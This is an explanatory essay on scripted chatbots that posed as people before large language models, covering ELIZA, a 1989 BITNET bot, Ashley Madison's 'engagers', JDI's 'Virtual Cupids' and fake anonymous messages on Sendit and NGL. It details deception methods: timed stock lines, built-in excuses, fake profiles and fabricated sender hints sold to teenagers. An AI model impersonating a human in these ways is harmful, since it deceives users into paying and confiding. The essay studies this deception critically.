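# What deceptive commercial chatbots before large language models reveal about human susceptibility to machine deception

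## How scripted bots worked and what it means to be fooled by one

A scripted bot is a program that talks by choosing, by rule or at random, from lines that somebody wrote or recorded beforehand. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, compose their replies instead. Companies and criminals were running bots that posed as people long before LLMs existed. The bots pretended to be women on dating sites, friends on messaging apps, sales callers and bank staff. Each bot had an operator, the company or person who ran it and took the profit.

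Many of these programs were bad at conversation. Some had only a few dozen stock lines, and one question off the script, such as "what did I just tell you about my sister?", would have exposed them. People still paid, confided in the bot, or followed its instructions. They didn't ask such a question partly because of how the bots worked and partly because of how people listen to anyone.

### Stock lines, keywords and recordings

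The crudest technique is to send stock lines on a timer. Suppose a man joins a dating site at eleven at night. Four minutes later he gets a message from a woman in his town: "hey, still up?" He asks whether she lives near the harbour. Ninety seconds later a second message arrives: "im a bit shy lol, tell me about you". The program sent that line because the ninety seconds were up, without reading his question, and would have sent it whatever he wrote, or if he had written nothing. The skill lies in writing lines that fit after almost any message, as many flirtatious lines do.

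Keyword matching responds to only a word or two of what the person types. The program scans each message for words on a list, and each listed word has its own replies. Some replies have a gap that the program fills with the person's own phrase. If someone types "I am worried about my brother", the program finds "I am", changes "my" to "your", and sends "How long have you been worried about your brother?" That feels like listening, but if the same person later types "I am off to bed", the same rule produces "How long have you been off to bed?" If the program finds no keyword, it sends a reply that suits any message, such as "go on".

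On the telephone, operators used clips of an actor speaking some sentences, laughing and apologizing, which software or an employee played in turn. A woman picks up and hears "Hi, sorry, can you hear me okay?" She asks who is calling. When she stops talking, the next clip starts: "Oh good, this line's been awful all day. I'm ringing about your boiler cover." The voice sounds human because it is a recording of a human, and the complaint about the line can later explain any answer that doesn't fit. A feature of the persona that explains its mistakes is a built-in excuse. If an employee picks the clips, or takes over from the program partway through, the system is a hybrid bot, and it is hard to say how much of the deception was due to the machine.

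### ELIZA

Keyword matching goes back to ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first chatbot. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method by imagining a foreigner with little English and a good ear. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

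ELIZA did this with pairs of rules. A decomposition rule such as (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces, the third of which is "hate". A reassembly rule such as (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts that third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Keywords also had ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" could outrank "I" and produce the better reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program used every reply under a rule before repeating one, and when it found no keyword, it could sometimes return to something the user had said earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

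ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users could explain away its ignorance in the same way. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He gave no count, so his remark is only anecdotal evidence, but some participants still judge ELIZA to be human when researchers include it in Turing tests today.

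The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program that only manipulates words. It does not require deception. In a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew what it was, but she still confided in it and was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of her conversations with it.

### A bot that strangers met without warning

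In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Mark Humphrys (2008) describes what happened when people talked to such a program without knowing it was there. As an undergraduate at University College Dublin, he had written a version of ELIZA that insulted its users, asked prying questions about their sex lives and disputed their answers. It had no memory and reacted only to the latest message. Fellow students who tried it knew it was a program and got bored. In February 1989 he connected it to BITNET, a university network, so that it answered messages sent to him while he was logged out.

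On 2 May 1989 a user at Drake University in Iowa wrote to Humphrys and chatted with the program for almost an hour and a half. The time-stamped log, which Humphrys put online in *The Full Conversation*, shows that the program sent one insult nineteen times in identical words and one question about the user's sex life nine times. The user noticed the repetition, and after thirteen minutes he asked, "are there two people on your username?" Five minutes later he wondered whether the other side had its "silly sayings on some sort of control", and then he wrote, "you sound like a goddamn robot that repeats everything." The program sent the sex question again, and he answered it. In the last minutes he was still trying to explain the replies as the work of a slow typist who kept ready-made phrases on command.

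Humphrys himself concludes in *The Turing Test* that the user was "convinced he was talking to a human being". The log mostly supports this, since the user was still taunting "little markie" at the end, but "convinced" is a bit strong for someone who had brought up robots himself. He also remarked early on that the exchange was "becoming fun", so he may have had less at stake than his temper suggests. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that a speaker who gets strange replies invents more and more complicated explanations for them, until the explanations become too much and he gives up his whole picture of whom he is talking to. The Drake user had to adjust his picture a good deal, but he did not give it up.

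Luck also helped fool the user. When he demanded that the program type something new, it matched "new" to a list of holiday words and sent "paris is a beautiful city", which he took as a sign that he was talking to a person. The program's rudeness probably helped more. Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* points out that anything suspicious about the program could pass for the manners of an unpleasant person. Humphrys adds that anger and boasting kept the user from thinking, and he considers writing the lines far more important than any AI. He quotes Jake Kaufman, who gave 500 versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand" to his bot Jenny18, which posed in 2001 and 2002 as a young woman looking for sexual chat.

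The case shows that a program with no memory can keep someone talking for an hour and a half, but one conversation is not enough to estimate how often that would happen. Humphrys reports that other people who came across the program without warning that spring backed off at once, though he does not say how many there were.

Humphrys said his program had passed the Turing test in this episode, "depending on how one defines the rules". In the usual format, derived from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and has to say which are machines. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, used a similar format. For its first round, the organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and had them rank six programs and four people from least to most human. Such judges know that machines are present and their only task is to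 identify them, whereas the Drake user had no such task. When someone put Humphrys's program on the web in 1998, openly labelled, one visitor typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" three times in a row to see what it would do. A low score from judges who are looking for machines is therefore weak evidence that a bot would fail to fool a lonely man on a dating site.

### Why the question does not come up

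Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, fits this difference well. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people take what others say as honest unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't even think to doubt it. He regards this as a sensible policy because most people are honest most of the time, and conversation would break down if everyone checked everything. The drawback is that people believe a liar who triggers no suspicion.

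Most experiments on lying cannot test this directly, because they ask people to judge whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who typically watched or heard short statements by strangers and sorted lies from truths without special aids. They got 54% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards belief even when the task was to find liars. Police officers, judges and other professionals did no better than laypeople when both groups judged the same statements. People talking with the speaker were more inclined to believe than onlookers were, and a bot's target is always the person talking with it.

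Critics object that laboratory lies are unlike real ones because many are trivial, nobody suffers much if they fail, and the setting limits what the two sides can say to each other. Bond and DePaulo reply that accuracy stays within a few points of 50% even in studies of murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies under interrogation. They raise another objection themselves, which seems more serious. A laboratory judge must decide on the spot and can't find out more, whereas people outside the laboratory usually discover a lie days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or a third party. In this respect, the experiments underestimate people's ability to catch lies.

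In another respect, the experiments overstate how well people detect lies, because asking them to judge honesty is itself a trigger for suspicion. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without a trigger, detection of lies as they happen is "near zero, not 54%". His favourite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as another participant and whom, he says, real participants almost never suspect. He bases this on his own experience as a researcher and gives no count, but the situation is closer to meeting a bot on a dating site than the experiments behind the 54% figure are, because in both cases people are deceived about who they are dealing with.

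The liars in this work were all human, so it didn't measure whether people can tell a program from a person. Applying it to bots is an inference, though a fairly modest one, and Levine himself now applies the theory to people's dealings with AI in *Automated Trust* (2026). This research also counts against the idea that bots worked only on unusually gullible people. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, recent replications found that trusting people believe more of what they hear, true or false, and are no worse overall at telling lies from truths.

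### Four meanings of "fooled"

Writers on these cases tend to say that a bot "fooled" its users without specifying which of at least four situations they mean, and each situation requires different evidence. Below, "detection" means concluding that the other party is a machine; a vague feeling that something is off does not count. "Disclosure" means telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

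| Outcome | What would show it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered a machine | A full log without doubts or test questions, and surprise when the truth comes out | Doubts that the person kept private |
| Suspected but went on | Doubts in the log, followed by more messages or payments | Calling a human "robot" as an insult |
| Knew and did not mind | Continued use after a disclosure that the person clearly read | Claiming afterwards to have known, to save face |
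| Detected and left | A test question or an accusation, then silence | Boredom, or running out of money |

The Drake user belongs somewhere between the top two rows, and Weizenbaum's secretary in the third. A payment doesn't show which of the first three rows a person belongs in, since people in any of them might pay. Those who detect a bot and leave are the hardest to find, because they have little to complain about and rarely write to a newspaper. Surveys can find some of them. The editorial *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* summarises a survey by Junger and colleagues of fraud victims and people who had nearly become victims. The near victims were the larger group, and knowing about fraud had helped them in roughly half of the cases. If bots followed the same pattern, a collection of victims' stories would miss most of the people who met one.

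### How far to trust each kind of source

The best source on whether people noticed a bot is a field experiment, in which the researcher sends a bot to people who do not expect one and counts everybody, including those who leave. Leaked code and internal company records are the next best source on that question and the best source on how a bot worked, since nobody wrote them to impress the public. They can show how many users a bot contacted and how many then paid, but not what those users believed.

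Court filings rank third. Investigators can force a company to hand over documents, which journalists cannot, but a complaint presents only one side's case, and a company that settles often admits nothing. Personal accounts are less reliable about numbers and anything the teller would rather forget, though they are often the only evidence of what someone was thinking at the time. An account that comes with a log, as Humphrys's does, is worth several without one, because readers can check the story against the log and disagree. Security vendors' warnings rank last because vendors gain from alarm, and a warning about what a bot could do is not evidence that the bot has done it.

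## Ashley Madison: fake women who sold message credits

Ashley Madison is a dating site for married people who want affairs. Its owner, the Toronto company Avid Life Media, opened it in 2002 and for more than a decade created many of the female profiles itself. Staff called these fake profiles, and the software that sent messages in their names, "engagers". The case is unusually well documented because hackers published the company's source code and internal emails in 2015, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, sued the company a year later. The records give good evidence of what the software did and who paid, but much less of what the men believed.

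### From a free account to an unanswered message

Christopher Russell, who owned a small bar in Chesapeake Beach, Maryland, was 40 and going through a divorce when he saw an advertisement for Ashley Madison. He later told his story to Kushner for *Scammers and Spammers* (2016).

Joining was free. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes a welcome message that promised each new member "thousands of women" in his city who wanted a discreet affair. When a man clicked through to find them, engager profiles appeared in his search results, and the software behind them sent him winks, stock messages and automated replies.

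Russell soon got an alert that a woman had viewed his profile. The site blurred her picture, and he had to buy credits to see it properly and to contact her. He didn't at first, but more approaches arrived every day, until he thought "all these women want to talk with me" and paid $100 for 1,000 credits. The women who had approached him then didn't write back. "I just figured they're not interested anymore," he told Kushner. He stopped logging in after a few months, and learned about the bots only when news of the hack broke in July 2015.

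Russell never got the kind of strange answers that the Drake University user had to explain away. He paid because of approaches that could have come from anyone, and then he got silence. The company designed the site to work this way. In its terms of service, which Light (2016) quotes in *The Rise of Speculative Devices*, it stated that its own profiles "message with Guest users, but not with Members". Guests were users who hadn't paid. The FTC also found that the engagers' messages went to people without credits. In an internal email that the journalist Annalee Newitz published and Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes, the company data analyst Haze Deng called the arrangement reasonable because the bots would never answer a paying member, and so would not lead him on indefinitely. The arrangement also meant that a paying member could not ask an engager a question and get a stupid reply.

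Russell was suing the company when he gave his account, and according to Top Class Actions he only suspects, in retrospect, that bots sent the messages. Nobody has matched the women who contacted him to entries in the leaked database. But his story fits how the software worked, and he has no obvious reason to invent the detail that he shrugged and gave up.

### How the company made the women

A man could look closely at a profile before he paid, and the company put effort into the fake ones, which employees called "angels". According to the FTC, staff copied photographs and personal details from members who had been inactive for a year or more. Newitz (2016), in *Ashley Madison admits using fembots to lure men into spending money*, adds that some of the photographs belonged to women who had closed accounts on the company's other sites.

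The first fake woman, Sensuous Kitten, dates from early 2002 and was the tenth member in the database. Her profile read, "I'm having trouble with my computer … send a message!" This gave her a built-in excuse and gave the man a reason to write, which meant he paid.

Later the company tried to produce angels in bulk. In a 2013 email that Kushner quotes, the executive Keith Lalonde complained that staff who wrote them one at a time were getting writer's block. In another, he described a "fraud-to-engager tool" for building profiles and suggested renaming it. For the launch in Japan, he took more than 10,000 lines of text from English-language profiles and hired translators. He did not tell them what the work was for, "though most figure it out".

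Managers also checked the results. In a July 2012 exchange published in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, an employee asked whether he could reuse photographs in different states. His colleague Sandra Simpson refused, because many members travelled and might spot the duplicates. She also objected to a batch in which every woman had declined to state her ethnicity, since a row of matching profiles would look suspicious. Nothing in the published leaks shows similar care over what the bots said.

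Rumours of the fake women reached the public well before the hack. Doriana Silva, a former employee, sued the company for $20 million, claiming that typing more than 1,000 fake profiles had injured her. The company countersued and produced pictures of her on a jet ski. Newspapers covered the dispute in 2013, and both sides dropped their suits early in 2015.

### What the code did

Newitz's Gizmodo article *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* prints 29 opening lines from the chat program's leaked code. Six are just "hi" or "Hi", and the others include "hey there", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". Newitz suspects that the repeats were meant to make some greetings come up more often. If the man replied, the program had a few longer lines, including one that described the woman as "sexy, discreet, and always up for kinky chat". Newitz could not rule out that more lines existed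 elsewhere. None of the published lines uses what the man typed, so on this evidence the program was cruder than ELIZA.

The programmers put more thought into timing and coverage. They explained in code comments that they randomised the start times "so engagers don't all pop up at the same time". They wanted one chat engager for every state or province that had non-paying men. Some men could hear from an engager every few minutes. Bulk mail went to straight men on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. One code correction carried the note "Stopped engaging gaymen", so the software had presumably been sending messages from fake women to men who were looking for men. Developers also had to exempt the engagers from the site's spam sweeps, which would otherwise have deleted them.

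The bots had to work in 31 languages and about 50 countries. Kushner reports that the company translated their lines with a website, translate.com. The translations were probably clumsy in places, but clumsy wording is easy to overlook in a stranger's message like "anybody home?" A man who became suspicious of the grammar would still have had to pay to reply.

One program seems to have been an exception to the rule that engagers left paying members alone. It served men who had bought the $250 "guaranteed affair" package, which offered a refund if they met nobody within three months. According to Light, a man could claim the refund only if each month he sent 18 priority messages to women he had not contacted before, sent five virtual gifts and spent an hour in chat, which used up well over half of the package's 1,000 credits. Newitz says the program chatted to such a man, urged him to spend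 credits, and then passed him to what the code called an "affiliate". Newitz guessed that the affiliate was an outside firm that supplied a real person to chat with, or possibly an escort service. If a person did take over, this part of Ashley Madison was a hybrid bot. The code alone doesn't show who the affiliates were or how many men reached one.

Other evidence also counts against a strict guests-only rule. A later review by the accountants Ernst & Young found programs "striking up conversations with paying male customers", according to NBC Connecticut's *Ashley Madison Facing FTC Probe Over Use of Fembots*, which cites Reuters. That may refer to the guarantee program, or it may loosely describe men who became customers afterwards. For most men, the evidence better supports the sequence in the FTC's complaint, in which a man received a message and then paid to answer it.

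### Counting the engagers and the men they contacted

Newitz found 70,572 accounts with a database marker for profiles a bot could use, and only 43 of those were male. The FTC counted 28,417 engager profiles on the site in 2014, of which 3 were male. The two figures are probably compatible. Newitz counted every marked account in a worldwide database that leaked in 2015, which may well have included profiles that bots no longer used. The FTC counted profiles for one year, in a case about American consumers, though it did not explain its method. The company did not have 70,000 separate bots, because both figures count profiles and the same software could use one profile after another.

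The database also recorded when an engager had last contacted each member. About 20 million of the site's 31 million men had a date for bot mail, and about 11 million had one for bot chat. These are counts of men, not messages, because the database held only the latest date for each man. Light treats both figures as message counts, and Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* does the same for mail. The true number of messages must be much larger, since many men heard from engagers repeatedly.

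Newitz had at first misread the same dates as showing when members last checked their messages or opened a chat, and reported that at most about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active women. Fortune (2015) repeated a related claim that only 2,409 women had ever used the chat. The company objected, Perkowski and the reader pointed to the relevant lines of code, and Newitz retracted the estimate of 12,000 within days. The dates recorded contact by bots, and the 2,409 were the few women a bot had tried to chat with. The code referred to 550 data tables, but the hackers had released only four, none of which recorded what human members did. The unfounded figure of 12,000 still circulates.

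The leak therefore can't show how many real women used the site. Some certainly did, since men and women wrote to Newitz about affairs and relationships that began there. According to the South China Morning Post, Noel Biderman, the chief executive until the hack, had boasted that the membership was 70% male and 30% female. His successors put the ratio at five men to one woman. The FTC's totals for American profiles are almost exactly five to one, at 15.8 million male and 3.2 million female, but they include everyone who ever filled in the form, even people who never came back. Newitz later put the share of women at about 5%, based on the company's emails.

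### Did the engagers cause the purchases?

The most quoted number in the case, taken from the company's internal documents, is that engagers produced 80% of first purchases. In Uproxx's breakdown, 59% of the men who bought credits did so after a bot contacted them, and another 21% did so to write to a fake profile. Only 19% paid after talking to a real woman.

The 80% figure counts buyers who had dealt with an engager before they paid, not those who would have kept their money without that contact. About 65% of all the men in the database had received bot mail, whether they paid or not, so most purchases would have followed contact with an engager even if engagers had persuaded nobody. Some men were surely ready to pay when they arrived. But the 21% chose a woman who did not exist and paid to write to her, so the company deceived them about what they were buying, even if they would otherwise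 have paid to write to someone else.

Better evidence comes from Canada, where the company switched its engagers off in early 2011 and on again 14 months later. Executives discussed the results in an April 2012 email thread, and Gizmodo Australia published Newitz's account of the charts. Revenue and the share of guests who became paying customers both fell when the engagers were switched off and rose when they returned. Monthly revenue rose from roughly $60,000 to $110,500 after their return. If nothing else changed, the engagers brought in about 46% of the higher figure, which is a large share but well short of 80%.

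Sales fell when the engagers were turned off and rose when they were turned back on, so coincidence is a less likely explanation than it would be after a single change. Still, this was one country with no comparison group, and advertising or prices might have changed at the same time. The 14-month interval began in early 2011, so it ended in March 2012 at the earliest, and the executives had at most about eight weeks of sales to look at after the restart. Guests who had joined while the engagers were off were getting these messages for the first time, so the early jump may have been bigger than the lasting effect. The engagers very probably raised revenue, but how much they added over a year is uncertain.

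Most men never paid. According to the FTC, a little over 1.4 million Americans bought something on the site between 2002 and 2015, or about one buyer for every eleven male profiles. That ratio is imprecise because the site did not verify email addresses, so the profiles include duplicates and jokes. The men who didn't buy may have recognised the messages as automated, found the price too high, or merely been curious, and no source shows how many had each reason. In August 2015 the company, while defending itself, stated that about 70% of its revenue came from repeat purchases. If that is right, a good deal of the money came from men who already knew what their first credits had brought them.

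### What kept the deception hidden

The FTC's complaint alleged that a consumer had "no way" to determine whether an engager profile was fake. That is nearly true of a single profile, because the photograph and details had belonged to a real woman, and an opening message of "hi" could also have come from one.

The lack of replies afterwards also did little to expose the bots. According to Deng's email, the average paying man sent custom messages to 16 to 18 different women, each with about a 35% chance of being an engager. So roughly six of the women he paid to write to did not exist and could not reply. The other ten or more were supposed to be real, but men heavily outnumbered women on the site, so many of them presumably did not answer either. A man could not have told from his unanswered messages which ones had gone to software. Being ignored is common in online dating, and Russell's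 explanation, that the women had lost interest, was the usual one.

A man who became suspicious had reasons to keep quiet. To complain, he would have had to tell his bank or a government office that he had been trying to have an affair. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* (Morris, 2016) cites a CNN Money report that the company told customers who disputed charges that it would mail records of their activity to their homes. One of those customers said he had demanded a refund because he had found out that the women were bots.

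Avid Life Media tried to stop outsiders from warning the men. In January 2015 Biderman emailed his staff that Wikipedia's article about the site had a new section on the fake profiles, which he called "really problematic", and the head of social media promised to change the article back. Motherboard reports that the company also paid $70,000 to settle a dispute with three people over a critical review site, AshleyMadisonSucks.com, and $5,000 for the site's address.

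The company disclosed in its terms of service that it created profiles to interact with guests, that the profiles' messages were "computer generated", and that users could never meet the women pictured. It also acknowledged there that these profiles were "NOT conspicuously identified as such". The terms ran to about 10,340 words by Light's count and never used the word "bot", and the link to them was small and pale beside the "I Agree" button. Light found these disclosures in a copy from February 2015, before the hack, and again in January 2016, though Kushner reported soon afterwards that the passage on simulated communications was gone.

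Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015) quotes Newitz on emails in which Biderman and his lawyers discussed how to disclose the bots without admitting wrongdoing. The terms seem to have come from that discussion. The company could cite them in a dispute, but they are not evidence that the men knew about the bots. Kushner also raises the argument that the men enjoyed themselves anyway, but the leaked files contain nothing that could test it.

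A man in Orange County, California, did work out that bots were messaging him. He kept getting notes that asked "Are you online?" from women who, as far as the site showed, had never looked at his profile. He experimented a little and then complained to the state's attorney general. He didn't need to catch a bot in a bad answer, because the pattern across many messages was enough. Light later saw the same pattern. He registered as a man seeking women, hid his profile, and stated in it that he was gay and wanted no contact with anyone. In just over three months the site sent him 75 automated messages encouraging him to connect with women. None of the women could have seen his profile, though Light could not tell how many of theirs were fake.

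Users regularly complained about bots, according to Newitz, though no source gives a number. The FTC's "no way" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could ever have found out. A man had to compare messages to notice the bots, but most men probably read each message as an approach from a different woman.

*How Ashley Madison conned users into paying to flirt with fembots* (Reed, 2015) recounts that when the attorney general's office wrote to the company, the company replied that "criminal elements" were creating the fake profiles and offered refunds to users who had paid to flirt with these profiles. The company's own emails show that this answer was false. The complaint did not make the deception public.

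### The hack, the admission and the settlement

Hackers with a different grievance, who called themselves the Impact Team, exposed the company. On 13 July 2015 they displayed a message on two of its customer-service computers, demanding that it shut down Ashley Madison and a sister site. The company refused, and in August they published data on more than 36 million accounts, followed by the source code and emails. Some of the people exposed had paid the company $19 each to delete their records.

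The company admitted to the bots only in July 2016, under new management. The Ernst & Young review it had commissioned confirmed that its programs had impersonated women. According to Fortune (2016), the reviewers found that the company retired its fake American, Canadian and Australian profiles during 2014 and the rest by late 2015. Until then, some American users kept exchanging messages with foreign engagers. The new president, James Millership, said that "bots are widespread in the industry". The FTC's 2014 settlement with another operator, JDI Dating, lends his claim some support.

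The FTC, thirteen states and the District of Columbia settled with the company, by then renamed ruby Corp., in December 2016. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it agreed not to create fake profiles. The settlement was for $17.5 million. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Owner of Ashley Madison Enters Settlement*, the company paid $1,657,000 and the authorities suspended the rest because it had shown them it could not pay more. That payment covered the poor data security and the false promise of deletion as well as the engagers, and it equaled about thirteen days of the site's estimated American revenue for 2015.

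## JDI Dating and Sendit: fake messages with a tiny label or none

Ashley Madison disclosed its engagers only in its terms of service. JDI Dating, an English company with 18 dating sites, also marked the fake profiles themselves, so its case is a better test of whether a label protects people. The FTC settled with JDI in October 2014. Eleven years later, the US government sued the maker of Sendit, an anonymous-message app for teenagers, over fake messages that carried no label for more than three years.

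### The "VC" mark

Anyone could set up a free profile on JDI sites such as flirtcrowd.com and cupidswand.com. According to the FTC (2014), new users immediately began getting messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby. To reply, they had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month. One fake profile, "HeidiHi" from Arlington Heights, described a "curvy" and "easygoing" woman who loved sporting events and her family.

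JDI called these profiles "Virtual Cupids". Truth in Advertising's *Feds Settle with Dating Websites over 'Virtual Cupids'* quotes the FTC's complaint, which alleged that the company's computers sent the messages "at specific intervals measured from the consumer's date of enrollment". This is the timer technique at its simplest. Two users who compared inboxes might have found that they received the same messages the same number of days after joining, but strangers on a dating site have little reason to compare inboxes.

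The share of approaches that were fake is less clear. The FTC's press release said they were "almost always" fake. The complaint used the weaker phrase "in many instances", according to ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*.

The only sign that a profile was fake was a small "v" inside a larger "C" in its top right corner. JDI explained the mark in its terms and conditions, where it described the fake profiles as part of "an effort to promote broader user, member and/or subscriber activity".

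### Why the FTC did not accept the mark

The FTC argued that users were unlikely to see the mark, "much less understand" it. Someone who did notice the two letters in a corner could easily have taken them for a badge of paid or verified membership. Users could join without opening the page that explained the mark.

The mark's timing was a worse defect. The mark was on the profile, but the first approach often came as an emailed "wink" from an "interested single" in the area. In many instances, the complaint alleged, users had to buy a membership before they could see the mark, so the warning came too late to inform that purchase.

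American consumer law forbids companies to misrepresent a material fact or deceptively leave one out. A correct statement somewhere on the site therefore doesn't help the company much if an ordinary user still believes that a woman in Arlington Heights has winked at him. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014), an online disclosure "must be unavoidable" and stand out enough for an ordinary consumer to notice, read and understand it. JDI must make the disclosure before a person agrees to enrol and must not contradict it elsewhere.

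The order let JDI keep its Virtual Cupids if it told people at enrolment that some messages would come from computer-generated profiles. That warning alone would leave users to guess which messages those were, and many would presumably have forgotten it by the time a flattering one arrived. But the order also forbade JDI to misrepresent messages as coming from the people pictured, so the warning would not excuse another email about an "interested single".

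No court decided whether the mark was good enough. JDI neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC didn't say in its announcement how many users had noticed the mark. The FTC's view that people would overlook the letters is a plausible judgement. JDI paid $616,165, the price of between 20,000 and 62,000 months of membership. That sum doesn't measure what the fake profiles earned, because the case also covered automatic renewals, and the FTC said JDI often kept billing people who had tried to cancel.

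### Sendit's "engagement posts"

A Sendit user picks a prompt such as "ask me anything", and the app creates a link, which the user posts on Snapchat or Instagram. Friends who click the link can reply, and the app puts their replies in the user's inbox without their names or pictures. Iconic Hearts, a company in Santa Monica, California, launched Sendit in 2018. Its founder, Hunter Rice, modeled it on party games like truth or dare, with advice from a 13-year-old relative. By mid-2021 people were downloading it 10,000 to 20,000 times a day.

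The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Iconic Hearts wrote many of the replies itself. According to the complaint, the company sent about 279 million fake messages, which it called "engagement posts", from early 2021 until at least late 2024. It used just over 175 stock lines, so each went out roughly 1.6 million times on average.

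The fake messages included "whos ur crush?", "do you have trust issues?", "I know what you did" and "did you get with him or not", as well as questions about drugs or sex. Most would fit nearly any teenager. "Did you get with him or not" doesn't name the boy, so a girl with a particular boy in mind supplies the name herself, and may then wonder how the sender knew. Mistakes also made the messages more believable. One ended "like more then I thought I would", with "then" in place of "than", as a friend might write it.

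The program did less than any other bot described so far. The complaint describes single lines with no conversation after them, so the software never had to process replies.

### Which friend sent it?

On a dating site, a suspicious person can study the photograph, search for the name or ask a question. A Sendit message had no name, picture or history, but that gave users no reason for suspicion because the app removed those details from real messages too. The U.S. Department of Justice says users could not tell from the messages alone that they were fake, which seems right in this case.

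Messages with so little in them would normally not be very convincing, but Sendit's were believable because the user had just invited friends to write anonymously, and some of them did. The fake messages arrived in the same inbox and looked the same as the real ones. The button below each fake message read "who sent it?", which implied that a person had sent it. A user who wondered about the sender would have guessed among friends, with no reason to consider software. Asking the friends would have settled little, since a real sender might also deny it.

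The button led to an offer of "Diamond Membership", which usually cost $8.99 or $9.99 a week and promised to help identify senders. Unlike Christopher Russell, who heard nothing after paying Ashley Madison, a Sendit user who paid got made-up evidence that the sender existed. The complaint describes a test from November 2023, in which a user shared a prompt privately so that no real person saw it. The user still received messages, including "your smile is cute:))". The user then bought the membership and clicked to find out who had sent three of them. Each time, the hint was that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. Someone who got one such hint would have had fewer possible senders to consider and more confidence that one of them had written the message.

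Until at least June 2024, the hints about real messages were not much better, giving only details such as a city, a type of phone or the name of one of the sender's friends. Members generally had to pay another $29.99 to see a display name.

A user could have detected the fake messages by posting a link that nobody would see and waiting for replies. TechCrunch journalists did nearly this with Sendit and a rival app, NGL. According to Gizmodo Australia, they posted links on Instagram, deleted them immediately, and still received replies. An ordinary teenager would be unlikely to think of this test, since the point of posting the link is for friends to see it.

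Some children and teenagers realised anyway that the messages were fake. The complaint says that many of them felt manipulated and used words like "cruel", "hurtful" and "creepy". It doesn't say how many there were or how they found out. By February 2022, there were enough refund requests and complaints about the membership for Apple to threaten to remove Sendit from its app store, but many of these may have been about the useless hints or the weekly charges. Rice assured Apple that real people would send all the messages, but according to the complaint, the company kept sending fake ones for more than two years.

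### The company's answer

Iconic Hearts did not immediately respond to The Record's request for comment for *FTC alleges messaging app violated child privacy law, duped users into subscriptions*. In February 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the government had copied its allegations from an earlier case against NGL, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026). The company says the complaint contains no facts showing that Sendit sent fabricated messages to children under 13 to sell subscriptions, or that the company knew it was collecting children's data. It filed another brief supporting dismissal in March, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app files reply in support of dismissing US FTC's COPPA* (2026). No court had ruled by then on whether the allegations were true.

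The argument about children under 13 may have some merit, because the complaint states that more than 116,000 users gave an age under 13 in 2022 but doesn't trace any fake message to one of them. The argument is weak against the broader charge, because the 279 million messages, the list of lines and the exchange with Apple all concern Sendit specifically.

Iconic Hearts had also described the system when it sued NGL for allegedly copying it. In the lawsuit, the company said it had developed "Engagement Messages", which drew users back to the app by putting content in their inboxes after a period of inactivity. Gizmodo Australia noted that the company did not specify whether this content was fake questions. Still, the company's description, TechCrunch's test and the government's screenshots together make it very likely that Sendit automatically sent messages that looked like replies from friends.

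The effect on sales is much less certain. The complaint says Iconic Hearts took in tens of millions of dollars from Diamond members, but some of those members were trying to identify real friends. The government also alleges that the fake messages led more people to subscribe, but it offers no comparison like the one from Canada, where Ashley Madison switched its engagers off and on again.

### NGL and labels on the messages themselves

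NGL also collected anonymous messages through posted links, and its developer had previously worked on Sendit. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's office accused NGL of sending fake messages that seemed to come from real people and of selling subscriptions on a false promise to reveal the senders. KOAA's *Anonymous messaging app allegedly sent 'fake' messages, exposed kids to 'cyberbullying'* quotes two of the messages, "Are you straight?" and "I know what you did". The second is also on Sendit's list. FTC commissioner Ferguson wrote that if the allegations were true, NGL had designed its messages to make minors "doubt their social worth".

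NGL and its two co-founders settled for $5 million and accepted a ban on offering the app to anyone under 18. The company called some of the claims "factually incorrect", according to RetailWire, but it changed the app.

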